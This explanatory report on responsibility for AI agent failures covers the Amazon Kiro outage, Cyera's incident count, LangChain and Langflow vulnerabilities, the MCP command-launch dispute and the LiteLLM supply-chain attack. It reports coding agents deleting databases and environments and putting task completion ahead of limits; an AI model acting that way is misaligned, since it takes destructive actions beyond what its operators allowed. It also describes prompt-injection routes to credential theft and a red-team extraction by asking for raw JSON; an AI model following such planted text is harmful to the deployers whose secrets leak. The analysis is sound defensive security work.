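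Amazon's retail business faced the same question in March. *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) explains that the Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes, which Amazon denied. Roytburg cites CNBC's report of an internal note in which Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. The outage that Amazon did connect to an AI tool is a reason for caution about relying on approval, because the agent's advice could affect the website only through an engineer, who followed it.

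### Cyera's 188 cases

A collection of similar failures could show whether the Kiro outage was unusual. Halamish and Tokarev (2026), in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, gathered 7,246 public reports of AI incidents between September 2023 and May 2026 for the security company Cyera. Their sources included the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor, the security press and discussions among practitioners. They sorted the reports with a series of prompts to Claude Opus 4.7 and reviewed the results by hand, which left 344 cases relevant to businesses. In 188 of them, an AI system did damage in a company's live systems without any attacker.

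The most common serious failure was deletion. Halamish and Tokarev count 65 such cases, including wiped databases, files and cloud resources. In almost all of them, a coding agent could run commands or change a code repository, and destructive actions required no confirmation. They attribute the failures across the wider collection to agents that put finishing the task ahead of limits a human engineer would respect. Other recurring problems were excessive permissions and, in the cases of runaway bills, the lack of a spending limit.

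The totals need care because the three main categories contain 59, 22 and 137 cases, which add up to 218 rather than 188, and Halamish and Tokarev don't explain the overlap. Their chart shows 69 deletions, but their text gives 65. In an earlier version of the article, they mention three separate incidents that each cost $47,000, so they may have included the same story more than once.

They also include some cases only loosely about agents, such as a customer-service database at the retailer Sears that anyone could reach online. The collection repeats the Financial Times account of the Kiro outage without Amazon's denial, so it isn't independent evidence for that account.

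Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from December. They attribute the rise to companies letting agents act unattended. That is plausible, but more agents in use and more journalists looking for such incidents would produce the same rise. They admit that their sources favour dramatic incidents, and they have no count of the tasks that agents completed safely or of similar accidents caused by people. Their collection therefore can't provide the comparison between agents and people that Amazon's argument depends on.

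Cyera sells security products for AI agents, so it has a reason to present the problem as large and preventable. Halamish and Tokarev, writing for Cyera, recommend requiring explicit approval before any irreversible action, which could have stopped Kiro's deletion. They also recommend never giving an agent more authority than its user has. According to the Financial Times, Kiro had the same permissions as its operator, so that rule would not have prevented the deletion.

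Adversa AI, another security company, examined nine cases in which coding agents destroyed data, including the Kiro outage. It estimates that perhaps half happened because users had disabled the safeguards. In most of the nine, the model was attempting something ordinary, such as clearing a cache, and the damage came from how the computer interpreted the command. Fixing those technical details could prevent many accidental deletions, but Kiro reportedly deleted the environment on purpose.

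## Vulnerabilities in LangChain and Langflow: when the library is at fault

In the PocketOS and Kiro cases, an agent made a bad choice with permissions that somebody had given it or left within reach, and nobody could trace the loss to one piece of faulty code. LangChain's developers could trace CVE-2025-68664 to a flaw in langchain-core, the central part of their open-source library for building agents. The flaw could let an outsider steal a deployer's passwords and access keys. The developers disclosed it on 23 December 2025, accepted it as their own error and released a fix the same day.

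Responsibility for repairing a flaw this clear is easy to assign, but responsibility for an attack that exploits it is harder to settle. The most likely attack also needed a model that followed planted text, and deployers remained exposed until they installed the new version.

### How ordinary data became trusted

An agent has to store messages, tool calls and logs, and read them back later. LangChain converts each item to text, a process called serialization, and rebuilds the item when it is needed. Some items are LangChain's own objects, such as a prompt template, and others are plain data, such as a customer's address. LangChain marks its own objects with a reserved key, "lc". When it reads the text back, it turns anything with that key into a working object and leaves everything else as data.

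This is safe only if outside data can't pass for one of LangChain's objects. The usual precaution is escaping, which means wrapping any outside data that contains the reserved key so the program reads it as data. According to the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), LangChain's two storing functions did not escape data containing the key. An outsider who got the key into stored data could therefore make LangChain treat that data as one of its own objects.

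Cyata (2025), the security company that reported the flaw, calls it "the absence of code". The functions that store data had lacked an escaping step for two and a half years. Cyata's researcher had been studying the functions that read data back, and found a missing line harder to notice than a wrong one.

The worst consequence was that an attacker could obtain secrets such as access keys. Developers often keep these keys in environment variables, which are settings that a program receives when it starts. One kind of LangChain object stands for a secret, and for convenience the library filled in its value from those variables by default. An attacker could also make LangChain create other objects from an approved list. Most of them are harmless, but at least one sends a network request as soon as it is created, and that request could carry a secret to the attacker even if the attacker never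 saw the agent's replies. Cyata suspected that an attacker could also run arbitrary code directly, but did not find a way.

The flaw affected every version of langchain-core before 0.3.81, and those from 1.0.0 until the fix in 1.2.5. Cyata reported it on 4 December, and LangChain acknowledged the report the next day. Besides adding the escape, the developers changed three defaults. LangChain now reads environment variables only if a developer asks it to, rebuilds only a restricted set of objects, and blocks a type of template that can run code.

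### A steered model and a missing escape

Suppose the bookshop's agent uses an unpatched version of LangChain, and a customer puts a prompt injection in an order's delivery notes. The injection steers the model into putting the reserved key in a metadata field of its response, separate from the text the employee sees. LangChain logs the response. When it reads the log back, it treats the field's contents as one of its own objects and replaces them with the shop's access key for the model. This can happen even if the shop's own code does nothing unusual.

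In the advisory, reproduced in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-373* (2026), LangChain's developers list 12 uses of the library that made an application vulnerable. They call the model's response fields the most common route of attack. This is a judgement about what attackers could do, since neither the developers nor Cyata reports an actual theft.

Both the model and the library pass the but-for test in the bookshop example. The key would not have entered the log if the model had ignored the delivery notes, and it would have stayed there as harmless text if LangChain had escaped it. But escaping closes the route completely, whereas no model provider can yet promise that its model will never follow planted text. Several of the 12 routes don't even depend on a model error, because an application could, for instance, load a poisoned document or a cached result directly.

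LangChain was also the cheapest cost avoider by a wide margin. Its developers could correct the storing functions once for everybody, and Cyata cites about 98 million downloads of the library in the preceding month. (Automated systems often download the same library repeatedly, so there were far fewer deployers than that.)

The shop could have limited the damage by keeping fewer secrets where the agent's program could read them, but it could hardly have prevented the flaw. Cyata advises developers to treat everything a model produces as untrusted, and a careful shop might have checked the model's replies before showing them to customers. It had much less reason to inspect data that LangChain had stored for its own use. Burgess's principle that whoever receives something is responsible for acting on it fits this case better than it fit a host with a valid token, because LangChain received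 the data and could have checked it for the key.

### Why the published scores differ

Security teams commonly decide what to repair first using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10. LangChain's advisory gives this flaw a score of 9.3, or "critical". In January 2026, analysts at NIST, the US standards agency that runs the NVD, gave it ratings that produce a score of 8.2, or "high".

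Both ratings describe an attack that is easy to carry out over a network. The attacker needs no account, and the victim doesn't have to do anything. Both also list a serious loss of secrecy, a small loss of integrity (the attacker can alter some data) and no loss of service. They differ only on "scope", which records whether the harm crosses from the flawed component into another one under separate control. The advisory marks scope as "changed", unlike NIST's rating of "unchanged".

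In version 3.1 of the system, the ease of attack contributes 3.89 points in both cases. With unchanged scope, the harm contributes 4.22. The total is 8.11, and the system always rounds up to the next tenth, giving 8.2. With changed scope, the harm contributes 4.72, and the formula multiplies the total by 1.08:

(3.89 + 4.72) × 1.08 ≈ 9.3

Neither record includes a reason for its choice, but there is a case for each. A library has no permissions of its own. LangChain runs inside the bookshop's program, so reading that program's environment variables crosses no boundary that the operating system enforces, which favours "unchanged". But the stolen key may open the shop's customer database or its account with a model provider, which are separate systems with their own access controls. Seeing the flaw as a way into those systems favours "changed".

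So the analysts disagreed about where one component ends and the next begins, as do the four parties to an agent. Their disagreement can matter because an organisation that sets deadlines for fixes by severity may allow a few days for a "critical" flaw and several weeks for a "high" one. The bookshop can't learn from either score whether it uses LangChain in one of the 12 affected ways.

### Old errors in new software

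Researchers found several other flaws in LangChain and in LangGraph, its companion library for agents that keep a record of their work. All are types of error programmers have known about for decades.

| Flaw and score | Kind of error | Applications at risk | Made public | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-67644 (7.3) | SQL injection: outside text becomes part of a database command | Those that let users filter an agent's saved history, kept in an SQLite database | December 2025 | langgraph-checkpoint-sqlite 3.0.1 |
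| CVE-2026-27022 | The same kind of injection | The same, with a Redis database | February 2026 | langgraph-checkpoint-redis 1.0.2 |
| CVE-2026-28277 (6.8) | Unsafe deserialization: reading stored data can run code | Those where an attacker can supply the stored data | March 2026 | langgraph-checkpoint 4.0.1 |
| CVE-2026-34070 (7.5) | Path traversal: a file name leads outside the intended folder | Those that load prompt settings from outsiders | March 2026 | langchain-core 1.2.22 |
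| CVE-2026-55443 (no NVD score in June) | Path traversal, and following links out of the folder | Those that take file paths or search patterns from an untrusted source, including a model | June 2026 | LangChain 1.3.9 |

In *LangDrained*, an article for Cyera, Tokarev (2026) stresses how old-fashioned these errors are. In the SQLite case, LangGraph's developers handled the values in a user's search filter safely but inserted the field names directly into the database command. As the table shows, each flaw affects only applications that use a particular feature in a particular way, so Tokarev overstates the risk in writing that the flaws expose "any enterprise LangChain deployment".

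Two of the LangGraph flaws are much worse together. *From SQLi to RCE* (Porat, 2026), written for the security company Check Point, explains that the SQL injection lets an attacker make the database return a fake saved state. When LangGraph rebuilds that state, the second flaw lets the fake state run commands on the server. The security news site The Hacker News (2026) lists severity scores of 7.3 and 6.8 for the two flaws. A team fixing flaws in order of score might have left the second until last.

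Porat reported both flaws on 19 November 2025. LangChain fixed the SQL injection in three weeks, which broke the exploit chain, and fixed the other flaw in March 2026. Other researchers found the same two flaws independently that winter, so attackers might have found them too.

LangChain acknowledged the flaw in LangGraph. Blaming the deployer for letting strangers write the filter would have been unfair, because LangGraph offered the filter as a way to search, and a developer who knew that it protected the values would naturally assume that it protected the names too.

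LangChain could not install the fix for its users, though, because, as Check Point notes, every team using LangGraph runs it inside its own application. LangChain's hosted service uses a different database and was not vulnerable to this chain. Railway could protect its customers by changing its own servers, but the maker of a library can only publish a new version, which users must install themselves.

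A fix can also miss part of the problem. CVE-2026-34070 affected the functions that load prompts from files, and LangChain published the fix in March, almost four months after Tokarev's report. Three months later, NVD's *CVE-2026-55443 Detail* described prompt loaders that still did not keep file paths inside a trusted folder. A deployer who had promptly installed the March version had to update again.

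### What LangChain accepts as its own bug

LangChain publishes rules for reporting flaws in its open-source code. It accepts reports of leaked credentials, attacks on its release process such as malicious packages, and faults that affect default behaviour or common settings. It excludes faults in a developer's own code, faults in deprecated features, and problems that appear only after a developer has weakened a secure default.

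It also excludes prompt injection by itself, because LangChain's frameworks are "not designed to protect against a model being manipulated through its inputs". Prompt injection counts only if it is used to exploit a real flaw in the code, as it could be with CVE-2025-68664. LangChain's company-wide policy, *Responsible Disclosure*, also excludes prompt injection unless the reporter shows that it is exploitable.

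Developers are responsible for the rest. LangChain's *Security policy* tells them to give an agent only the permissions it needs, and to assume that it may use any credential in every way the credential allows. If a database login permits deletion, they should expect the model to delete something. If PocketOS had built its agent with LangChain, this policy would have made PocketOS responsible for the token's excessive permissions.

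Responsibility therefore depends largely on LangChain's defaults. Until December 2025, the library read secrets from environment variables unless a developer turned this off, so a leak through that feature was a fault in LangChain's default behaviour. The feature is now off by default. A developer who turns it on has relaxed a secure default, and under the current rules LangChain could decline a report of the same leak. The new default has moved much of the responsibility for using the feature to the deployer. This is reasonable if developers understand the warning, but it would be less reasonable if they needed the feature for ordinary work.

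LangChain doesn't always define its responsibility as narrowly as it could. Its rules treat running a developer's own configuration as expected behaviour, which could be stretched to cover a developer who loads a stranger's prompt settings, but LangChain published CVE-2026-34070 as its own flaw. Its reporting programme had accepted 25 of 190 submissions by early December 2026. That ratio is weak evidence that LangChain avoids responsibility, because the rejected submissions include duplicates and unchecked AI-written reports. Cyata earned $4,000 for its report, but the programme no longer pays bounties, so researchers have less incentive to look for flaws.

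In a case from November 2026, the fault lay with the deployer. *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) describes an authorised test of a customer-support assistant built with LangChain, carried out for the security company Quarkslab. The assistant refused the first 130 attempts to make it reveal how it worked. When the testers asked for raw structured data instead of prose, it started to leak its tool calls, the verdicts of its safety filter and internal procedures meant for support staff.

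El Yadini concludes that the framework was not at fault. In his mock version, built to demonstrate the attack, the application sends the model's output to the user unfiltered. LangChain handled data only as data. The application's developer decided what customers would receive and was the one who could have removed the internal material first.

These rules cover only which reports LangChain will act on. Who must compensate a deployer for a stolen key depends partly on the library's open-source licence.

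### When the duty passes to the deployer

Langflow is a separate product from LangChain, despite its name. People use it to build agents by connecting boxes on a screen, and they can publish a workflow for visitors to run without logging in. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), Langflow also accepted a replacement workflow from the visitor, including program code, and ran that code on the deployer's server with no isolation. Langflow's developers had intended to offer public access, but not to let visitors supply their own code.

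They published their advisory at 20:05 UTC on 17 March 2026, according to OSV's *GHSA-vwmf-pq79-vjvx* (2026). Sysdig, a security company, set up decoy servers within hours. Its *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) reports that the first attack came at 16:04 the next day, about 20 hours after the advisory. Nobody had published attack code, and Sysdig thinks the attackers worked from the advisory. Less than five hours after the first attack, one of them was copying keys from a decoy's environment variables. Sysdig saw only six internet addresses in the first 48 hours, and four of those probably belonged to one operator, so this was not yet a mass attack.

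Before 17 March, most deployers could not have known about the flaw, and Langflow's developers were responsible for finding and fixing it. They had also had a warning in 2025, when attackers used another Langflow flaw, CVE-2025-3248, to run code without logging in. The developers fixed that flaw by requiring a login at the affected entry point. It would have been sensible to check for the same danger at entry points that had no login by design.

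Once the advisory was out, deployers had a duty too, even without a working fix. They could turn off public workflows, block the vulnerable entry point or put the whole server behind a login, as Sysdig recommended. On 25 March, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities under attack. It gave federal agencies until 8 April to apply the maker's mitigations or, if there were none, to stop using the product rather than wait for a fix.

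A patch that doesn't work complicates this. The release notes for Langflow 1.8.2 mentioned a fix, and both the NVD and GitHub's advisory database listed that version as safe. Engelberg and Ouzan tested it for the security company JFrog and found on 26 March that the attack still worked (*Langflow CVE-2026-33017*, 2026). No official release contained the fix yet, so they recommended a nightly build, an automatically produced development version that a cautious business might reasonably refuse to run.

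A deployer who installed 1.8.2 was following the guidance from the maker and in two public databases, which is hard to call careless. The duty to update can pass to the deployer only if the new version fixes the flaw and the notice about it is correct. The public records of LangChain's flaw have a smaller problem of this kind. The OSV record lists only versions before 0.3.81 as affected, but the NVD also lists 1.0.0 to 1.2.4. A deployer whose scanner relied only on the OSV record could have missed the flaw in those later versions.

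Langflow (2026) announced version 1.9, which the NVD lists as the fixed version, on 13 April. This was 27 days after the advisory and five days after CISA's deadline. The announcement opens with a new AI assistant and doesn't mention the flaw, though it links to fuller release notes. A deployer who read only the announcement would not have known that the update was urgent.

The remaining question is how long a deployer should have to install a working patch. Sysdig puts the median time for organisations at about 20 days. CISA allowed 14 days for this flaw, down from 21 for the one in 2025, according to Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025). Attackers needed 20 hours to exploit it. It makes more sense to set two deadlines than one. A deployer can usually block public access within a day of a serious warning, and can then take a week or two over the update. A single deadline of 20 hours would put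 almost every deployer in the wrong, including those sensibly testing the update first, and one of 20 days would excuse leaving a server open to attack for nearly three weeks.

Some deployers don't update within any reasonable time. CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) reports attacks from 19 August 2026 on a flaw that Langflow had fixed in version 1.7.1. Version 1.8.2 was out by March, so anyone still vulnerable had ignored updates for about five months. Apart from the thief, the deployer is mainly responsible for a theft at that stage. After a successful attack, the deployer has to replace the key that signs Langflow's login tokens as well as update, because the flaw exposes that key.

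Severity scores are only a rough guide to which updates are urgent. Sysdig compared two Langflow flaws. Attackers had targeted about 7,000 servers through CVE-2026-33017, which scored 9.3, but Sysdig found no earlier report of anyone exploiting the other flaw, which scored 9.9.

Langflow's later history makes it harder to blame deployers for being slow. Averlon's *CVE-2026-48519* describes another way to run code through the same public workflows. The developers closed it only in version 1.9.2. IBM, which now issues security bulletins for Langflow, disclosed three more code-execution flaws on 24 August, according to Security NEXT's *「Langflow」に複数の深刻な脆弱性* (2026). *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, 2026) reported attacks through another flaw on 1 September, and eSecurity Planet's *Critical Langflow Flaw Under Attack* (2026) described further attempts in October.

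On 28 October, IBM disclosed two critical flaws in versions 1.0.0 to 1.12.8. *MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026) traces one to an automatic login that was on by default and gave any visitor administrator access. Earlier fixes had shortened how long that access lasted, but visitors could still get it. A deployer that had installed every update up to 1.12.8 was still exposed to strangers unless it had changed the default or kept the server off the public internet. After so many warnings, deployers could fairly have been expected to keep it off the public internet.

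## The Model Context Protocol dispute: a flaw in the standard or in the products built on it

LangChain's developers accepted that the missing escape was their own error. In 2026, the security company OX Security reported a danger in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard Anthropic created for connecting models to tools. Anthropic, by contrast, replied that the software was working as intended. The two companies mostly agree about what the software does, but disagree about whether Anthropic or the makers of products built on MCP should have added a check.

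### How the local connection works

An MCP server is a program that provides an agent with tools for tasks such as searching a folder or querying a database. The agent's orchestration layer includes an MCP client, which connects to the server. Despite its name, the server often runs on the same computer as the client. When it does, the two usually communicate over STDIO (standard input and output), the channels through which a program reads and writes text.

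Under the Model Context Protocol specification, the client launches a local server as a subprocess, a second program under the client's control, so that the server can offer its tools. The client's configuration contains the command to run. In the bookshop, the command might be "python" followed by the name of the file that holds the shop's order tool.

Most developers don't write this step themselves but use an official software development kit (SDK), ready-made code for a particular programming language. The kit passes the command to the operating system without checking that it starts an MCP server. If the command starts something else, the kit reports an error, but only after the command has run. The kit could hardly query the program first, because a program can't respond until it is running.

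This was reasonable for MCP's original purpose. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now houses the standard, MCP's developers designed it for a single AI application talking to a local program. The person who wrote the configuration usually owned the computer and could run any command on it anyway. The design becomes dangerous when someone else can write the configuration.

### What OX Security found

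OX Security reported on 15 April 2026 that many products let outsiders influence the command. Suppose the bookshop builds its agent with a web-based tool that has a page for adding MCP servers. If any visitor can open that page and enter a command, the shop's computer will run it with access to whatever keys and customer records the tool can read.

OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* describes four ways this can happen.

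| How an outsider influences the command | Examples | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The product lets users enter any command | Agent Zero; LiteLLM, which requires a login | A CVE for each; LiteLLM fixed |
| The product checks the command, but an attacker can get around the check | Flowise, Upsonic | A CVE for each; Upsonic added a warning |
| Planted text makes a coding agent change its own configuration | Windsurf | A CVE for Windsurf; similar tools ask for a click first |
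| The product hides the local option, but its server still accepts it | DocsGPT, Letta | Both fixed their hosted services; a CVE for DocsGPT only |

The exposure figures in OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* are much less certain than the examples. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post that quotes OX's full study, attributes 73 million downloads to MCP's Python kit, 57 million to LiteLLM (a library for reaching many companies' models) and 22 million to FastMCP, which helps developers write MCP servers. The 152 million total counts some installations twice, because a developer who installs FastMCP also downloads the Python kit. It also includes many programs that only ever start a fixed command.

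OX counted 7,374 public servers with Shodan, a search engine for devices connected to the internet. Its announcement gives no method for the larger figure of "up to 200,000", which is 27 times as high. A Shodan result shows that a server is reachable and what it seems to be running, but finding out whether an attack would work requires a separate test. OX reports running commands on six live platforms, which is good evidence that the danger was real but can't establish how common it was.

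### What Anthropic replied

OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026, according to flyingpenguin. Anthropic declined to change the design but, after the first report, added advice to its security documentation that STDIO adapters "should be used with caution". OX told Anthropic it intended to publish, and says Anthropic raised no objection.

Many accounts of the dispute mix Anthropic's words with OX's. OX quotes Anthropic as calling the behaviour "expected". In a longer sentence that flyingpenguin takes from OX's study, Anthropic calls it "an explicit part of how stdio MCP servers work" and says it believes the design is "a secure default". OX also paraphrases Anthropic as saying that developers are responsible for checking the input. The paraphrase is probably fair, but the closest direct quotation comes from LangChain, which called this "the responsibility of the application author".

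LangChain was answering a report about its own MCP adapter, which passes commands to Anthropic's kit. It placed responsibility on the application, while FastMCP's developers cited the standard, replying that their software launches a program "by design, per the MCP specification". A developer who used either library could reasonably have assumed that somebody else had dealt with the danger.

### The case for leaving the standard alone

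Anthropic's best argument is that the function's whole purpose is to start a program. Commands reach the kit only as text, so it can't distinguish one written by the bookshop's developer from one a stranger typed into a form, but the product that collected the command can. LangChain could fix its serialization flaw by adding escaping without blocking anything its users needed, whereas a rule that blocks unfamiliar commands would also block legitimate servers.

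Other developer tools work the same way. ARMO, another security company, accepts that OX's research is real but points out that files such as editor settings, installation scripts and Git hooks have long been able to run commands on a programmer's computer. It thinks OX singled out MCP because of Anthropic's name. But some of those tools have since added checks, which weakens the comparison as a defence of Anthropic. Microsoft's Visual Studio Code editor, for example, asks users whether they trust a folder before it runs the folder's tasks.

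The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends STDIO for local servers because it restricts access to just the client, whereas other programs may be able to reach a server that listens on a network port. The guide describes STDIO as "not inherently vulnerable".

Before OX got in touch, the standard's developers had also made products responsible for checking. In July 2025, *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025) proposed that any product that installs local servers with one click must show the user the exact command, warn that it may be dangerous and wait for approval. The project adopted the rule.

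That rule protects a person whose own computer will run the command. It doesn't help when a web-based product runs the command on its maker's or deployer's server, since the person who sees the warning may be the attacker. Delimarsky also justified the rule by saying that without explicit requirements, developers "may unknowingly create vulnerable installation flows", which supports OX's side.

### The case for changing it upstream

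OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* points out that the kit gave developers no warning when they passed a user's text straight into the command. OX argues that so many developers made this mistake that the design must have encouraged it. Other researchers had already reported five similar flaws, in products including LibreChat and Cursor.

Asking every product to add its own check is also unreliable because there are so many products. OX says the problem affects more than 200 open-source projects. If each of 200 projects independently had a 95 per cent chance of adding a correct check, ten would be expected to get it wrong, and the chance of all 200 getting it right would be about 1 in 28,500. Even if most developers are competent, a default that is safe only when everybody downstream is careful will fail somewhere.

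Flowise's developers knew about the danger, so they allowed only certain commands and removed special characters. OX got around these restrictions by telling one of the permitted programs to run something else. Flyingpenguin's author, who promotes his own security software, considers this the most important case because Flowise's developers did what Anthropic expected and their product was still vulnerable.

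OX proposed four changes, which it thought would protect everybody downstream at once:

- Clients would start servers only from a manifest, a fixed description of what to run, instead of from a free-form command.
- The kits would block high-risk programs by default.
- Developers would have to switch on a "dangerous mode" before using a command with changeable parts.
- Marketplaces would require a manifest signed by a developer whose identity they had verified.

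The Flowise case is a problem for the second proposal as well as for Anthropic. Many local servers start through general-purpose programs such as Python, which run whatever code they receive. Many ordinary servers would stop working if the kits blocked those programs, but allowing them might let an attacker get around the list just as OX got around Flowise's.

A software developer commenting under Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability* makes a related objection. Someone who publishes a malicious server controls both its code and the command that starts it, so if the kit restricts the command, the attacker can put the harmful code in the server instead. This objection is convincing for marketplaces, where OX placed a test entry in nine of 11. It is weaker for a web form, where the attacker may control only the command and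 have no program of their own on the machine.

"Dangerous mode" would at least warn developers, but OX's own example switches it on for an ordinary command that starts a Python file. If developers need the setting for routine work, many will copy it from a tutorial without thinking.

OX's technical article makes a better suggestion, which is that the developer write a list of permitted commands in advance and users choose only from that list. The kit could require the product's developer to supply the list, though Anthropic is right that the kit itself can't determine which commands are legitimate. The bookshop's developer might need to list only one command. A fixed list wouldn't suit a product such as Cursor, whose users expect to add servers its makers have never heard of. Such a product needs informed consent from the user, or a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the server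 can reach.

OX exaggerates how quickly an upstream change would take effect. MCP has ten official software development kits, and developers would need to update each product to the new version, as deployers of LangGraph had to do. Still, changing ten kits once is probably much less work than having hundreds of developers each find the same danger, so the kits' maintainers have a good reason to require a list of allowed programs where they can, even if it wasn't wrong for the kits to launch the programs they were told to launch.

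Product makers also have duties. Langflow's automatic login let any visitor open the settings page, add a server and run a command. Langflow could have required a proper login for that page without any change to MCP. OX found 915 Langflow servers on the public internet and reported the flaw on 11 January. It says the maintainers did not acknowledge it directly until 18 March.

### How a CVE names a culprit

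OX's advisory lists twelve CVEs from its research, all issued for downstream products rather than for MCP or its official kits. Because of how CVEs are issued, this doesn't show that independent experts examined the dispute and sided with Anthropic.

Under the MCP project's security policy, a researcher reports a flaw to the maintainers of the affected code, who assess it. If they publish an advisory, GitHub, which hosts the code, assigns the flaw a CVE as part of that process. Maintainers have no reason to publish an advisory for behaviour they regard as intended, so the lack of a CVE for the kits mostly reflects the maintainers' own view.

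The coding tools show how much can depend on a product's own rules. OX found that planted text could lead Windsurf, Cursor, Claude Code and others to change their MCP configuration. Of these, only Windsurf received a CVE, because it made the change and ran the command without asking. The others required at least one click, and their makers don't count a change the user has approved as a vulnerability. OX objects that users may approve the change without knowing what it contains. The objection is fair, since a click is good evidence of consent only if the user could see the command. OX's announcement lists Cursor among the tools open to a "zero-click" attack, but its FAQ limits this to Windsurf.

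Naming products has a practical advantage because a business that uses Flowise needs to know which version to install. If a single CVE named the Python kit, security scanners would flag every program containing it, including those that only start a fixed command. But twelve separate entries look like unrelated mistakes, and the developer of another product may not notice that the entries apply to that product too. OX told The Hacker News that leaving the matter to implementers "just obscures who created it".

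### Who can change the standard now

Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, in December 2025, about a month before OX contacted the company. But Tom's Hardware reported in April that Anthropic was still responsible for maintaining the official kits. This matters because a kit could require a list of permitted commands without any change to the standard, which specifies only that the client launches the server.

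Changes to the standard go through a public proposal with a sponsor. MCP also has a Security Interest Group, which anyone can join. According to Model Context Protocol, the interest group examines security proposals and passes them to the group responsible. OX's concerns fall within its remit, which includes how clients can verify the programs they start and how to isolate local servers. OX or an affected product maker could submit a proposal, but would have to persuade the maintainers.

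The project could have acted in July 2026, when it released a large revision of the standard. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists stricter rules for logging in to remote servers and a redesign of how clients and servers exchange messages. It lists no restriction on which commands a client may start, and none of OX's four proposals. The revised specification still describes STDIO as communication with a "client-launched subprocess" (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

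The project's security policy states that a malicious local server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run" and that the kit's STDIO connection "is not a sandbox". Deployers who want to run a local server with fewer privileges are responsible for enforcing the isolation themselves. The bookshop would therefore need to keep strangers from reaching the configuration page and run the order tool where it can't access the shop's other secrets.

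## The LiteLLM compromise: a failure that began outside every party's own code

Unlike the MCP dispute, which was about code Anthropic had written on purpose, the LiteLLM compromise involved code planted by attackers. In March 2026, they put malicious code into LiteLLM, a widely used open-source library, after tampering with another company's security scanner. No model malfunctioned, and a business could lose its passwords and access keys even if it had never heard of LiteLLM or the scanner.

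LiteLLM gives developers one interface to many models, so a program can switch between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google without separate code for each. LiteLLM can run as a library inside an agent or as a gateway, a server through which a company sends all its model requests. Either way, it belongs to the orchestration layer. Mozilla.ai, which makes a competing product, points out in *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* that a gateway holds the access keys for every model provider a company uses, so it is an unusually valuable target. Slashdot's *Popular LiteLLM PyPI Package Backdoored To Steal Credentials, Auth Tokens* puts LiteLLM's downloads at 3.4 million a day.

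Many deployers run LiteLLM without having chosen it, because it arrives as an indirect dependency. A dependency is software that another program needs in order to run, and an indirect dependency is a dependency of a dependency. Suppose the bookshop builds its agent on a framework that reaches its models through LiteLLM. The shop's developer may type only the framework's name, but the installer fetches LiteLLM too. LM Market Cap's *LiteLLM PyPI Supply Chain Attack* (2026) names two such frameworks, CrewAI and DSPy.

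### From a security scanner to the package index

Trivy is an open-source scanner developed by Aqua Security that searches software for known vulnerabilities. Thousands of projects run it automatically in their release pipelines, which test, build and publish new versions.

Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* dates the start of the attack to 19 March, when the attackers changed version labels in a repository for Trivy, a security scanner, to point to a malicious release. On 24 March, LiteLLM's pipeline fetched Trivy without specifying a version and ran the malicious release, which copied the token that LiteLLM used to publish on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public site where Python programmers usually download libraries.

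The attackers used that token to upload two versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, directly to PyPI. The source code on GitHub stayed clean, so a deployer who read it would have found nothing wrong. In 1.82.7, the malicious code was in the gateway. Version 1.82.8 also contained a file that Python runs whenever it starts, so the theft could begin even if no program was using LiteLLM. According to the official advisory, reproduced in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7* (Schaumann, 2026), the code collected login keys, cloud credentials and database settings. It also installed a backdoor disguised as a "System Telemetry Service".

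Suspicion first fell on the maintainers. FutureSearch, the company that first alerted PyPI, judged that afternoon in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that LiteLLM's author was "very likely fully compromised". LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) also suspected a maintainer's PyPI account. Within three days, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer had traced the theft to Trivy.

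*Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), the LiteLLM maintainers' account, lists three weaknesses in the project's own pipeline: every step shared one environment, that environment held long-lived publishing credentials, and nobody had pinned Trivy to a specific version. Correcting any of the three would probably have prevented the token's theft. The maintainers say the pipeline ran on a build service called CircleCI, while Snyk says the token came from GitHub's build service. The maintainers are more likely to know which service their pipeline used.

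### Forty minutes, or two and a half hours

LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts the time from upload to quarantine at two hours and 32 minutes, and Legit Security's *When Your Scanner Becomes the Weapon* estimates five and a half hours. Legit Security probably counted the time until PyPI deleted the files, which LiteLLM says had happened by 16:00.

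The 40-minute figure is hard to believe. PyPI received its first report 79 minutes after the upload, so a quarantine at 40 minutes would have come before any report. PyPI also counted more than 119,000 downloads of the two versions. At LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 installations a minute, 40 minutes would produce only 68,000 downloads, even if every one fetched a malicious version. Over 152 minutes, the same rate would produce about 258,000 downloads, of which the malicious ones would be 46 per cent. That fits PyPI's estimate that 40 to 50 per cent of installations took the newest version.

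The attack could have lasted much longer. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* explains that people found the malware because a bug made it keep starting copies of itself until the machine crashed.

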